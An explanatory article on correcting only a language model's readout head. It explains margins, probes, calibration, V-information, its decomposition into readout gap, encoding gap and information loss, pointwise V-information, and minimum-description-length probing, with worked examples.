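# When changing only a model's readout is enough: usable information, linear decodability and their limits

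## What is a readout, and what does it mean to correct only the readout?

A neural network turns an input, such as a photograph or a question in English, into a decision by computing a long list of numbers at each layer. The list at a given layer is the input's *representation* at that layer. The *readout*, or *head*, is the last and usually the simplest step, which maps a representation to scores or a decision. In a language model, a network that continues text, the readout is one large matrix and a rule for picking the next word.

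A network can decide wrongly because its representation lacks what the decision needs, or holds it in a form that the head cannot use. It can also decide wrongly because the head is badly set, even though the representation is good. A *readout-only correction* changes the decision after the network has computed the representation, and leaves the rest of the network frozen. The other option is to change the network that produces the representation, which usually means more training. Correcting only the readout takes far less compute, but sometimes it doesn't improve the decisions.

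### One question on its way through a language model

In *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?*, Villuri, Shaik and Doboli (2026) gave language models a numbered list of premises and a candidate conclusion. They then asked, "Does this conclusion follow from the premises by logical deduction?", and required a one-word answer, YES or NO. Their smallest model was Qwen3-0.6B, an open model with about 0.6 billion parameters (the numbers adjusted during training).

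A tokenizer first cuts the prompt into tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. For the Qwen3 models this vocabulary has 151,669 entries, according to the *Qwen3 Technical Report* (2025). The model replaces each token with a vector of 1,024 numbers and passes the vectors through a stack of layers. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, describe the work of a layer as two additions. An attention module gathers information from the current and earlier positions in the text and adds its result to the vector. Then a small network called a multi-layer perceptron (MLP) works on each position separately and adds its own result:

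h(layer) = h(layer before) + attention output + MLP output

After the last layer, the model normalises the vector, which mostly means rescaling it. The vector at the last position of the prompt, written h, determines the next word.

The readout begins with the *unembedding matrix*, W_U, which has one row of 1,024 numbers for each token in the vocabulary, about 155 million numbers in all. The score of a token, its *logit*, is the dot product of its row with h, computed by multiplying the two lists entry by entry and adding up the products. A function called softmax turns the logits into probabilities, each proportional to the exponential of its logit. The model then picks a token, for instance the one with the highest logit.

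For a yes/no question only two of the 151,669 rows matter, provided that the answer has to be one of the two words. Write w_YES and w_NO for these rows. The model answers YES if w_YES·h is larger than w_NO·h, so what counts is the difference:

m = w_YES·h − w_NO·h = (w_YES − w_NO)·h = u·h

This number m is the *margin*, and u is the difference of the two unembedding rows. The answer is YES if m is positive and NO if it is negative. Suppose the vectors had two entries instead of 1,024, with h = (2, 1), w_YES = (1.5, 0) and w_NO = (0.5, 1.5). The logits are then 3 for YES and 2.5 for NO. The difference of the rows is u = (1, −1.5), so m = u·h = 2 − 1.5 = 0.5 and the answer is YES, with a probability of about 62% against 38% for NO.

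The vector u is the same for every question, and the margin depends only on how far h extends along u. Two questions can produce very different representations and still get the same margin if they differ only in the 1,023 directions orthogonal to u. If the network encodes the correct answer in one of those directions, that has no effect on the answer it gives.

The sign of m describes a forced choice between YES and NO, and a model's free text can differ from that choice. When Villuri and colleagues let the larger Qwen3-8B write freely, 113 of its 1,200 replies contained neither word.

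### Probes, and how to score them

To find out whether a representation holds the right answer in some direction other than u, one can fit a small predictor to it. In *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes*, Alain and Bengio (2016) called such predictors *probes* and compared them to thermometers placed at many points of a machine. At each layer of an image classification network, they computed softmax(Wh + b) from the representation h and adjusted only W and b to match the correct labels as closely as possible, leaving the network unchanged.

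They used *linear* probes because of a puzzle about information. Whether a picture shows a lion is at most one bit of information, and no layer of a network can contain more information about it than the picture does. Yet in ResNet-50, a well-known image classifier, the probes' error fell from 99% on the raw input to 31% at the last block. The layers had put information already in the picture into a form that a linear classifier could use.

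A linear probe on the final h is mathematically the same as a linear head. It is a measurement when it runs alongside the network and a readout-only correction when it replaces u. Barez and colleagues repeat the familiar objection that a probe's high score does not show that the network uses the information the probe found. This is a serious problem for explaining the network's behaviour, but it matters much less for repairing a decision, because a new head can use information that the old computation left unused.

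Work in this field often measures success by *accuracy*, the share of correct answers, and by *AUC*, the area under the ROC curve. AUC is the chance that a randomly chosen YES case gets a higher score than a randomly chosen NO case. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is a perfect ranking. Suppose a model answers YES, meaning valid, whenever its margin is positive, and it gives two valid conclusions margins of 5 and 6 and two invalid ones margins of 3 and 4. It answers YES all four times, so its accuracy is 50%, but its AUC is 1 because both valid conclusions score higher than both invalid ones.

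*Log loss* takes a predictor's stated probabilities into account. A predictor that gives probability p to the correct answer has a loss of −log₂ p bits. The loss is 1 bit for p = 0.5, 0.15 bits for p = 0.9 and 3.3 bits for p = 0.1, so confident mistakes raise it sharply. On a balanced set of yes/no questions, a predictor that ignores its input has an average loss of at least 1 bit per question. The amount by which a given kind of predictor can get below 1 bit by using the representation is called usable information, or V-information, which the next section covers.

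### From one number to a small network

The table lists readout-only corrections in rough order of power, with the number of values to set for each on a two-answer question with Qwen3-0.6B.

| Correction | What replaces the old rule | Values to set |
|---|---|---|
| Move the threshold | YES if u·h > τ | 1 |
| Rescale the score | probability of YES = σ(a·m + b) | 2 |
| Refit a linear head | YES if v·h + b > 0 | 1,025 |
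| Low-rank change to the logits | W_U h − α(W_U V)(Vᵀh) | 1,024 for each direction in V, plus α |
| Nonlinear head | a small MLP applied to h | 262,657 with 256 hidden units |
| Head over several layers or positions | a small network applied to many vectors | 27.3 million in one published design |

Moving the threshold to τ = 4.5 makes all four answers correct in the imaginary case above. The real Qwen3-0.6B had a similar problem. It answered YES to all 1,200 questions, and fitting a single τ raised its accuracy from 50% to 81%. If half the candidates are known in advance to be valid, τ can be set to the median margin without any labels. Villuri and colleagues found that this worked as well as the fitted value.

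Rescaling mostly affects confidence. In *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017) divided all logits by a single temperature T, fitted on held-out examples. This makes the probabilities more or less extreme without changing which answer comes first. Temperature scaling therefore cannot lower accuracy, as *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026) points out, and for the same reason it cannot raise it. Platt scaling, an older method, also adds a shift b, which moves the threshold to −b/a. (In the table, σ is the function that maps any score to a probability.) As long as the scale a is positive, none of these adjustments reorders the examples, so AUC does not change.

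Only a refitted linear head can improve the ranking, because it replaces u with a new direction v. With more than two answers, the head needs one row per answer. In *Large Decision Models*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) refitted 26 rows, one for each letter that can label an option, with about 106,000 parameters in total.

A low-rank change acts on the logits of the whole vocabulary, so it can influence free text, where nobody has listed the possible answers. He, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *HeadEdit*, started from pairs of completions to the same prompt, one desirable and one undesirable. They computed the difference between the final-layer states of each pair, subtracted the average difference, and kept the few directions along which the differences varied most, which form V. At each edited step, the method shrinks the part of h that lies along V (α below 1), removes it (α = 1) or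 reverses it (α above 1), and then applies the unchanged unembedding matrix. For a yes/no question, this is weaker than a free refit because it can only turn u into one particular other vector.

Any linear head divides the space of representations with a flat boundary, which cannot separate some arrangements of cases. A nonlinear head can bend the boundary. In *Which Differences Matter?*, Lai, Yue and colleagues (2026) fitted rank-4, linear and MLP heads to a frozen model. Each head added a correction to the model's own scores for the candidate answers.

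The most elaborate heads take in more than one vector. Odonnat, Gnassounou and colleagues (2026) ran more than 144,000 linear probes in *Probing Transformer Representations Layer by Layer, Module by Module* and found that the final layer's output was often not the best place to read. *FunDM* (2026) accordingly puts small heads on the positions of the answer options in a frozen model, before its last layer. Rastogi and Saravia (2026) compared several head designs in *Small Heads, Strong Decisions* for decision models, which choose among listed options without writing any text. One of these, the 27.3-million-parameter design in the table, uses every token of the prompt and has four transformer layers of its own. However, Rastogi and Saravia also trained the network underneath, so their accuracy figures don't measure what a head can do by itself.

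### Changing the representation instead

Full fine-tuning continues training the whole network, so every parameter may change. *LoRA* (Hu, Shen and colleagues, 2021) introduced low-rank adaptation, which freezes each chosen weight matrix W₀ and adds to it the product of two thin matrices, B and A, so that the layer computes W₀x + BAx. A square matrix with 1,024 rows has about a million entries, while a rank-8 update to it has 16,384. For GPT-3, which has 175 billion parameters, low-rank adaptation reduced the file for each new task from 350 gigabytes to 35 megabytes, and the memory for training from 1.2 terabytes to 350 gigabytes.

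A readout correction differs from LoRA in where it changes the model. LoRA normally alters matrices inside the layers, which changes the final hidden state h. The same kind of update applied only to the unembedding matrix would be a correction of the readout. Size doesn't distinguish the two approaches, because LoRA can have fewer parameters than a head. The adapters that Lai and colleagues trained for comparison had 16.8 million parameters, while the correction described in *Safe Error Correction for Language Models* (2026), which takes only the final hidden state of Google's Gemma 4 E2B as input, has 34 million.

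Activation steering changes more than the readout, even though it changes no parameters. It adds a vector to the representation at some layer while the model is running, and, as *Activation-Conditioned Self-Distillation* (2026) explains, the remaining layers then process the modified state. HeadEdit could also be described as modifying a representation, h, but no layer comes after that h, and the result is identical to that of editing the unembedding matrix.

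### Why start with the readout

The first advantage of correcting only the readout is that it takes little computation. Because the network is frozen, it can be run once over the examples and its vectors stored. For 1,200 questions on Qwen3-0.6B, these vectors contain about 1.2 million numbers and fit in a file of about 2.5 megabytes, which is all that later steps use. *BackPlay* (2026), which trains a larger correcting head for another kind of language model, also notes that training needs no gradients through the frozen network, which saves computation and memory. For a linear head, the fitting problem is also convex, so training can't get stuck at a solution with a worse loss than the best one.

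The second reason to correct only the readout is that it usually takes fewer labelled examples, because there are fewer values to estimate. A threshold has one value, while a LoRA adapter has millions. This is only a rough rule, since even a linear head with 1,025 values can easily overfit a few hundred questions.

Steering a model's activations can also have side effects. *Forecasting Side Effects of Activation Steering* (2026) measured 67 behaviours in three open models and found that steering one behaviour widely disturbed others. The effects were not always symmetric. For example, steering towards A could strengthen B, while steering towards B weakened A. A separate head for one yes/no question avoids this risk because it leaves the model's other functions unchanged, and deleting the head restores the original model.

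Corrections to the whole vocabulary have wider effects. They affect every word the model might choose at the edited steps, and when the model generates text, each chosen word becomes input for the next step, so later representations change too. *Safe Error Correction for Language Models* describes training that penalizes drift from the original model's probabilities, for this sort of reason. Gemma 4 E2B also uses the same matrix to turn tokens into vectors at the start and vectors into logits at the end. Overwriting that matrix to fix the readout would change the representation too, so the correction has to be a separate term.

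These advantages matter only if the new head works. When Chen and colleagues trained only the letter rows on frozen features, they recovered almost none of the improvement that LoRA had produced, although LoRA had changed less than 0.5% of the parameters. In the logic experiment, by contrast, changing a single number gained 31 percentage points. Nobody could have told the two cases apart from the wrong answers alone, so we need another way to predict whether a new head will be enough.

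## How much can the best possible head of a given kind recover?

Mutual information is the wrong measure for predicting whether a new head will be enough. It comes from Claude Shannon's theory of communication and is the usual measure of how much information a representation contains about the correct answer.

X is the input, Z is its representation and Y is the correct answer, and all three vary from question to question. The entropy H(Y) is the lowest average log loss a predictor can reach without seeing the input. For a balanced set of yes/no questions, it is 1 bit. The conditional entropy H(Y|Z) is the lowest average log loss a predictor of any kind can reach from Z. Mutual information is the difference, I(Z;Y) = H(Y) − H(Y|Z).

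The problem is that "any predictor whatsoever" includes predictors with unlimited computing power. *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints* (Xu, Zhao and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of encrypted messages intercepted from an opponent. The messages have high mutual information with the opponent's plans, because someone with unlimited computing power could decrypt them. With RSA encryption and a known public key, such a person could compute the plain text from the encrypted text and vice versa, so both have the same mutual information with any label. Yet a program that classifies English text will do well on the plain text and hardly better than chance on the encrypted text.

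*Learning Optimal Representations with the Decodable Information Bottleneck* (Dubois, Kiela and colleagues, 2020) points out that mutual information stays the same under any one-to-one mapping. A tangled representation therefore scores as high as one in which a straight line separates the classes, even though a linear head can use only the second.

### Restricting the predictor

Xu and colleagues kept Shannon's definitions but restricted the predictors. A *predictive family*, V, is the set of predictors that an observer may use, such as all linear heads on a given representation. Each predictor f turns a representation z into a probability distribution f[z] over the answers. It also has a distribution f[∅] for the case in which it gets no input. The definitions are then:

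H_V(Y|∅) = inf over f in V of E[−log₂ f[∅](Y)]

H_V(Y|Z) = inf over f in V of E[−log₂ f[Z](Y)]

I_V(Z→Y) = H_V(Y|∅) − H_V(Y|Z)

Here E is the average over the distribution of questions, and inf is the lowest value that predictors in V can reach or come arbitrarily close to. The first quantity is the *V-entropy* of Y, the second is its conditional V-entropy, and the difference is the *V-information*, or usable information. If V contains every possible predictor, all three reduce to Shannon's quantities.

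The example in the previous section had two valid conclusions with margins of 5 and 6 and two invalid ones with margins of 3 and 4. Suppose that the representation is the margin m and that V contains the rules of Platt scaling, which give YES a probability of σ(a·m + b). The model's own rule has a = 1 and b = 0. Its average loss is 2.55 bits, much worse than the 1 bit of a coin toss, because it gives both invalid conclusions a high probability of YES. With b = −4.5a, all four answers are right, and the loss falls towards 0 as a grows. So H_V(Y|Z) is 0 and the V-information is 1 bit, the most that a yes/no label allows.

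The definition has one technical condition, which Xu and colleagues call *optional ignorance*. If some predictor in V gives the distribution P for some input, V must also contain a predictor that gives P for every input and when there is no input. A linear head with a bias term meets this condition because, with its weights set to zero, the bias can produce any constant probability. Temperature scaling alone doesn't meet it, because dividing different margins by the same number cannot make them all give a probability of 90%.

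Optional ignorance guarantees that V-information is never negative. The constant predictors belong to V, so the best predictor that uses Z is at least as good as the best one that ignores it. If Z and Y are independent, the V-information is zero. Dubois and colleagues show that H_V(Y|∅) equals the ordinary entropy H(Y) for classification heads that can produce any constant prediction. Only the second term, H_V(Y|Z), then requires training.

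Another property is *monotonicity*, meaning that adding predictors to V can lower the best loss but never raise it. The best head in a nonlinear family that includes all linear heads is therefore at least as good as the best linear head. *Multi-Head ProbeRM* (2026), which fits heads to frozen representations to score responses, applies similar reasoning to the head's input. If a head receives an additional vector, setting the new weights to zero reproduces the old head, so the best possible loss cannot rise. A trained head may still improve less than expected, or not at all, because of estimation and optimization errors.

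V-information also includes a familiar statistic as a special case. Suppose that Y is a number, and that each predictor in V is a normal distribution with a variance of ½ and a mean that depends linearly on Z. In units based on the natural logarithm, the loss is then (y − mean)² plus a constant. The constant cancels in the difference, which leaves

I_V(Z→Y) = Var(Y) − (mean squared error of the best linear regression) = R² · Var(Y)

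where R² is the share of the variance that the regression explains. Anyone who has reported R² for a linear probe has thus measured V-information, up to a factor.

### How computation can add usable information

In Shannon's theory, no computation on the input can increase its mutual information with the label. This is the *data processing inequality*: I(t(X);Y) ≤ I(X;Y) for any function t. It holds because an unrestricted predictor that has X can compute t(X) itself and then do anything that could be done with t(X).

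A predictor in V may be unable to compute t. If t is decryption and V is a set of ordinary text classifiers, I_V(X→Y) is close to zero but I_V(t(X)→Y) is not. This also explains why the error of the linear probes on ResNet-50 could fall so far between the raw picture and the last block. *Data Checklist* (Zhang, Behzad and colleagues, 2024) describes a feature as making existing information more usable without creating any.

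V-information depends on direction too, which is why its notation has an arrow. Modern cryptography relies on the assumption that some functions are easy to compute but very hard to invert. If V contains every function a computer can calculate in a reasonable time, the input of such a function has far more usable information about the output than the output does about the input.

Making the head larger does not always make up for a badly arranged representation. *From Entropy to Epiplexity* (Finzi, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) gives an example. A pseudorandom generator stretches a short secret seed into a long string, and no polynomial-time algorithm can distinguish the string from real randomness without the seed. Cryptographers conjecture that such generators exist. An observer with unlimited computation could try every seed, but to any practical observer the string looks random, whatever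 type of function the observer uses. There is no reason to expect trained networks to encrypt their representations, but the example shows that a perfect decoder can exist even when nobody can find or run it.

### Splitting the loss into three parts

Let L(q) be the average log loss of the present head q. Dubois and colleagues proved that the lowest average loss of any head in V on the representation Z is H_V(Y|Z). The proof is short because the definition of H_V(Y|Z) already includes a search for the best predictor. Refitting the head within V can therefore bring the loss from L(q) as close as one likes to H_V(Y|Z), but never below it.

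One can therefore add and subtract H_V(Y|Z) and H(Y|Z) to split the avoidable loss:

L(q) − H(Y|X) = [L(q) − H_V(Y|Z)] + [H_V(Y|Z) − H(Y|Z)] + [H(Y|Z) − H(Y|X)]

The term H(Y|X) on the left is the loss that would remain for a perfect predictor with the whole input. It is zero when the input settles the answer, as the premises of a logic puzzle do, and positive when, for instance, people disagree about the label. The three brackets are the *readout gap*, the *encoding gap* and the *information loss*. Suppose that a head has a loss of 1.4 bits, that the best linear head would have 0.6, that an unrestricted decoder of the same representation would have 0.1, and that the input settles the answer:

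| Part | Size in this example | What removes it |
|---|---|---|
| Readout gap | 0.8 bits | Refitting the head within V |
| Encoding gap | 0.5 bits | A larger family of heads, or retraining the network so that heads in V can use the information |
| Information loss | 0.1 bits | Changing the network, or taking the representation from a layer or position that still has the information |

None of the parts can be negative if q belongs to V. The readout gap compares q with the best head in V, the encoding gap compares V with a larger family, and the information loss can't be negative by the data processing inequality, since the network computes Z from X. If q lies outside V, the readout gap can be negative, for example when q is a good nonlinear head and V contains only linear ones.

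V-information alone doesn't measure the readout gap, because it depends on the best head in the family, whatever head the model has. *What Bayesian Updating Presupposes* (Wu, 2026), a philosophical work on causal learning, describes two systems that both have 1 bit of V-information, although one is never wrong and the other is wrong half the time. Qwen3-0.6B was close to the second case on the logic questions, until a new threshold corrected many of its answers.

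The size of the encoding gap depends on how well the representation fits the head. Dubois and colleagues call a representation *V-sufficient* if no other representation has more V-information about the label. They trained an image network with a small nonlinear head, varying the head's width, to tell whether a picture's class number was odd or even. Then they froze the network and fitted new heads of various widths to its two-number representation. They scored the new heads on the data used to fit them, to measure the best possible performance and leave overfitting aside. A new head of a given width did best on the representation trained for that width. The worst results came from new heads that were narrower than the original, such as a head of width 1 on a representation trained for width 16. The pattern was similar for eight-number representations and for the standard task with 100 classes.

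In principle, retraining the network can close this gap even for a very simple head. Dubois and colleagues show that if the input determines the label, there is always a representation on which the best head in V has zero loss. The network does the classification itself by putting each input into a region that the head maps to the right answer. Their proof assumes a network without limits, so it doesn't show that training will find such a representation.

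Information loss is hard to detect. If no two inputs share a representation, an unrestricted decoder can identify the input from Z, so the information loss is exactly zero however scrambled Z is, and the entire shortfall counts as encoding gap. H(Y|Z) is also difficult to estimate for long vectors. Xu and colleagues note that one popular estimator of mutual information cannot exceed the logarithm of the batch size, while another has a variance that grows at least exponentially with the true value.

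In practice, one can fit a much larger head and use its loss on new data as an upper estimate of H(Y|Z). If the larger head does far better than the best linear one, the encoding gap is at least about that difference. If it does no better, the information may be missing or may be in a form that neither head uses. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (2026) therefore warns against treating a linear probe's failure as proof that a structure is absent. It also helps to know how well the full input can predict Y. *How High Is 0.6?* (2026) pairs each probe score with this ceiling and with a floor. Similarly, *Conditional probing* (2021) uses conditional V-information to measure what a representation adds to a baseline.

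A related split in *Evaluating Self-Supervised Learning via Risk Decomposition* (Dubois, Hashimoto and Liang, 2023) gives some idea of the sizes involved. The study fitted linear heads for ImageNet classification to 169 image networks, nearly all of them trained by others without labels, and divided the error into four components. One of these, representation usability, is the error that comes from training the network without labels instead of directly on the task. It is large when a linear head cannot separate the classes, so it corresponds roughly to the encoding gap and the information loss together. It used to be the largest component, but it shrank steadily between 2016 and 2019. Since then the largest has been the error from fitting the head to a limited number of examples. In the three-part split, that error belongs to the readout gap, because a head refitted on a finite sample still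 falls short of the best head in V.

### The exclusive-or example

In the smallest example of an encoding gap, the representation is two numbers, x₁ and x₂, each independently +1 or −1 with equal probability. The label is "differ" if their signs differ and "same" if they agree, which is the exclusive-or function. The two numbers fully determine the label, so H(Y|Z) = 0 and the mutual information is 1 bit.

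Let V be the linear logistic heads, which give "differ" the probability σ(s) with s = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + b. The scores are b ± (w₁ + w₂) at the two "same" points, (1, 1) and (−1, −1), and b ± (w₁ − w₂) at the two "differ" points, so each pair averages b. Log loss is convex in the score, so spreading a pair's scores around their average can't lower the pair's average loss. The best head therefore gives every point the same score b, and since the two labels are equally common, the best b is 0. This head gives every point a probability of 50%, whatever its representation, and has a loss of 1 bit, so the V-information is 0.

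A linear threshold can still be right on three of the four points. For example, the rule "differ if x₁ + x₂ < 1" fails only at (−1, −1). No linear rule gets all four right. Under any linear score, the two points with equal coordinates have the same average as the two with different coordinates, so no threshold can have one pair above it and the other below.

| Head | Log loss | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
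| 50% for every point | 1 bit | 50% |
| σ(1 − x₁ − x₂) | 1.44 bits | 75% |
| The same boundary, with the best constant probability on each side | 0.69 bits | 75% |
| σ(−5x₁x₂) | 0.01 bits | 100% |

The second head in the table has the boundary just described. It gives the correct label a probability of 73% at three points but only 5% at (−1, −1), where its loss is 4.4 bits. Refitting it to minimise log loss would produce the first head. The average loss would fall from 1.44 bits to 1, removing a readout gap of 0.44 bits, but accuracy would fall from 75% to 50%, so someone who needs only a yes or a no would be worse off. AUC doesn't reflect the second head's higher accuracy either, because any linear score for this problem has an AUC of exactly 0.5.

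In the third row the boundary is still linear, but the head can assign any single probability to each side of it. The best head gives "differ" a probability of 0 at (1, 1) and two thirds elsewhere, so this family has 0.31 bits of V-information. "Linear" therefore does not fully describe a family, because how a head turns scores into probabilities can determine whether it recovers any usable information.

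The last head uses the product x₁x₂, which is −1 exactly when the signs differ. If this product is added to the representation as a third number, a linear logistic head can bring the loss arbitrarily close to 0, and the V-information rises from 0 to 1 bit. The mutual information is 1 bit with or without the product. The same multiplication could happen in an extra layer of the network, which changes the representation, or in a nonlinear head, which changes V. Only the nonlinear head counts as a readout-only correction.

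Log loss can also worsen in real training while accuracy barely changes. Ethayarajh, Choi and Swayamdipta (2021), in *Understanding Dataset Difficulty with V-Usable Information*, trained four language models for ten passes over SNLI, a collection of sentence pairs in which the first sentence implies the second, contradicts it or does neither. By the tenth pass, the estimated V-information on unseen pairs was at its lowest for all four models, although their accuracy had fallen only slightly from its peak. The models had begun giving the correct labels less probability long before they started choosing wrong ones more often. Log loss therefore gives an earlier warning of overfitting, but accuracy is closer to what matters if the system's only output is a choice, so it is safest to report both.

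### Usable information in a single example

V-information is an average over all questions. Ethayarajh and colleagues also defined a version for one example, *pointwise V-information* or PVI:

PVI(z→y) = −log₂ g[∅](y) + log₂ g′[z](y)

Here g is the best predictor in V without the input, and g′ is the best one with it. To estimate PVI, one trains the model twice, once with the real inputs and once with empty ones, and compares the probabilities the two versions assign to the correct label of an unseen example. On a balanced yes/no task, g assigns each answer a probability of 50%. If g′ assigns the correct answer 90%, the PVI is 0.85 bits, and if it assigns 10%, the PVI is −2.3 bits. The average PVI over the whole distribution is the V-information.

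Single PVI values can be negative, although their average can't. *Mecha-nudges for Machines* (2026) explains that a negative PVI means the model does better by ignoring the input. The model's answer can still be correct. If 90% of all labels are YES and g′ gives YES a probability of only 70% for a particular question, a correct YES has a PVI of −0.36 bits.

Ethayarajh and colleagues used BERT, a language model from 2018, as the family and found that correctly classified examples had a PVI 2.5 to 3 bits higher on average than misclassified ones across three datasets. In all three, predictions began to go wrong when PVI fell to about 0.5 bits. Some of the examples with the lowest values had wrong labels. For example, a grammaticality dataset listed "Cynthia chewed." as ungrammatical, and its PVI was −3.5 bits. On SNLI, PVI values had correlations above 0.8 between different models and above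 0.85 between training runs of the same model. On the grammaticality data, where there was less usable information, the correlations between models were only 0.40 to 0.65.

PVI can help someone repairing a head sort its mistakes. If the current head gets a question wrong but the refitted head gives it a high PVI, the representation held the necessary information and the current head failed to use it. A low PVI is harder to interpret, because an encoding gap, lost information or a wrong label can cause it. The average PVI of a subset is not its V-information, because g and g′ are the best predictors for the whole distribution. For example, a subset that contains only YES cases has zero V-information because every label is the same, but its average PVI may be high.

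### What the value depends on

The amount of usable information depends on the family of models used to extract it. For one set of tweets labelled as hate speech, offensive or neither, Ethayarajh and colleagues measured 0.72 bits with BERT, while Zhang and colleagues measured 0.65 bits with DistilGPT2, a smaller relative of GPT-2. This dependence has a more serious consequence for methods that train representations to prevent a given type of network from predicting a sensitive attribute, such as race or gender. Xu and colleagues tested such methods, developed by other researchers, on three fairness datasets. The methods worked well against the type of network used in training, but other types could still extract the attribute.

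The value also depends on the distribution of the data. Ethayarajh and colleagues point out that "That was great!" would have a different PVI in a restaurant review than in a film review. The definitions assume that the predictor is fitted and scored on the same distribution, so a V-information of 0.6 bits on textbook logic puzzles may not hold for legal arguments.

Finally, one has to find the best predictor. For a linear logistic head, the fitting problem is convex, so success depends mainly on having enough data. For neural networks, as Zhang and colleagues note, finding the best predictor in V is not guaranteed, and any measured value is an estimate. In their tests, they ignored values below 0.01 bits, because an estimate can be slightly above or below zero when the true value is zero.

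Xu and colleagues proved a bound on the error from limited data. Suppose one fits and scores the predictors on the same N examples, and that all their log-probabilities lie between −B and B. Then, with probability at least 1 − 2δ,

|true V-information − estimate| ≤ 4R_N + 2B·√(2 ln(1/δ)/N)

R_N is the Rademacher complexity of the family, which measures how well its log-probabilities can match random plus and minus signs on N examples. It is larger for more flexible families and typically shrinks in proportion to 1/√N, as the second term does. For 1,200 examples, B = 5 bits and 95% confidence, the second term alone is 0.78 bits. The true value on a balanced yes/no task must already lie between 0 and 1 bit, so the bound barely narrows the range. With 120,000 examples, the term falls to 0.08 bits. The bound is more useful for showing how the error scales with the data and the family than for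 putting error bars on a particular measurement.

A score on held-out data is more informative. No head in V has a true average loss below H_V(Y|Z), so apart from sampling noise, a fitted head's held-out loss can only overstate that limit. Good performance by a refitted head on enough new questions is therefore direct evidence that the representation is good enough for V. If the head does badly, the best head in V may be equally bad, or the fitted one may have had too few examples to learn from.

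## How much data does it take to learn the new head?

V-information describes how well the best head in a family can predict the labels, but anyone repairing a model has to find a good head from limited labels. Two representations can have the same V-information even if one requires far more labels to train a head that performs nearly that well. Voita and Titov (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length*, measured this difference by treating a probe as a way to send the labels in as few bits as possible.

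### Alice, Bob and the cost of a head

Alice has n representations and their labels. Bob has only the representations, and Alice wants to send him the labels. If they have agreed on a predictor p, the best code uses −log₂ p(y|z) bits for a label y with representation z, which equals the log loss. Without a predictor, they can use the *uniform code*, which takes n·log₂ K bits to send all n labels if each has K possible values.

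Bob doesn't have the head that Alice fitted, however. The *description length*, or codelength, of the labels therefore includes the cost of getting the head to Bob. The simplest method, a two-part code, sends the weights θ first and then the labels:

L(θ) − Σ log₂ p_θ(yᵢ|zᵢ)

Writing out every weight is wasteful. A linear yes/no head for Qwen3-0.6B has 1,025 values, which take 16,400 bits at 16 bits each. Writing out the 1,200 labels of the logic experiment without a head would take only 1,200 bits.

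The *variational code* saves bits by sending each weight only as precisely as the task requires. Alice and Bob agree on a prior distribution α over the weights, and Alice fits a second distribution, β. The codelength is

L_var = KL(β‖α) − E_{θ∼β} Σ log₂ p_θ(yᵢ|zᵢ)

KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far β has moved from α. Suppose the prior for one weight is a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and β has mean 1. The weight adds about 3.3 bits to the sum if β has a standard deviation of 0.1, and 6.6 bits if the standard deviation is 0.01. A weight that stays at its prior adds nothing. Training minimises the sum, and a more precise weight reduces it only if the precision saves more bits on the labels than it adds to the KL term.

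With the *online code*, also called the prequential code, Alice sends no weights. She and Bob agree on the form of the head, the random seed and the training procedure. Alice sends a first block of labels with the uniform code, and both of them fit the same head to it. She uses that head to encode the next block, they both refit on all the labels so far, and so on. If the blocks end at t₁, t₂, …, t_S = n, the codelength is

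L_online = t₁·log₂ K − Σ_{i=1}^{S−1} log₂ p_{θᵢ}(labels tᵢ+1 to tᵢ₊₁)

where θᵢ is the head fitted to the first tᵢ labels. Memorising labels doesn't shorten this code, because Alice encodes each label before any head has trained on it. *The Description Length of Deep Learning Models* (2018) applied the online code to whole networks and compressed the labels of MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, to 4.10 kilobits, about 2% of the uniform code.

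### An online code for 1,024 labels

Suppose Alice has 1,024 balanced yes/no labels and two representations to choose from, A and B. She sends the labels in five blocks, which end at labels 64, 128, 256, 512 and 1,024.

| Block | Labels the head has trained on | Bits per label, A | Bits per label, B | Total bits, A | Total bits, B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–64 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 64 | 64 |
| 65–128 | 64 | 0.5 | 0.95 | 32 | 60.8 |
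| 129–256 | 128 | 0.25 | 0.8 | 32 | 102.4 |
| 257–512 | 256 | 0.1 | 0.5 | 25.6 | 128 |
| 513–1,024 | 512 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 25.6 | 25.6 |
| All | | | | 179.2 | 380.8 |

A head trained on 512 labels does equally well on representations A and B, so that result alone doesn't show that B takes more than twice as many bits.

Voita and Titov also split the online code into a part for the labels and a part for the head. The part for the labels is the log loss on those labels of the final head, trained on all the data. Subtracting it from the total code length gives the part for the head. If the final head's loss is also 0.05 bits per label, the labels account for 51.2 bits, which leaves 128 bits for learning the head on A and 329.6 on B.

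Every bit Alice sends encodes a label, not a weight, so this split needs some justification. In *Does Compression Imply Generalization?*, Yang, Shi and colleagues (2026) call the difference the *regret*. They proved that when the network fits its training labels almost perfectly, the expected regret is an upper bound on the description length of the trained parameters. A linear head trained on many noisy labels won't fit them that closely, so the split is only a useful approximation in that case.

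### Real tags, random tags and random networks

Voita and Titov tested both codes on ELMo, a language model from 2018. Its layer 0 represents each word without context, while layers 1 and 2 also use the rest of the sentence. The task was to label each of 950,028 words of English text with one of 45 part-of-speech tags, such as noun or verb. The probe was a nonlinear network with two hidden layers of 1,000 units each. For comparison, they also ran a control task, in which each distinct word was given a random tag that it kept wherever it occurred.

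| ELMo layer | Accuracy, real / random tags | Variational code, kilobits | Online code, kilobits |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 93.7% / 96.3% | 163 / 267 | 173 / 302 |
| 1 | 97.5% / 91.9% | 85 / 470 | 96 / 515 |
| 2 | 97.3% / 89.4% | 103 / 612 | 115 / 717 |

At layer 0 the probe was more accurate on the random tags than on the real ones, because each word has one vector there and one random tag, while its real tag can depend on the sentence. But the probe had to learn an arbitrary tag for each word, and the random tags took 302 kilobits to send, compared with 173 for the real ones.

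The variational code also shows how large a probe each task needs, because the method Voita and Titov used removes units that take more bits to describe than they save in encoding the labels. On layer 1, the probe for the real tags kept 55 and 35 units in its two hidden layers, while the probe for the random tags kept 272 and 260.

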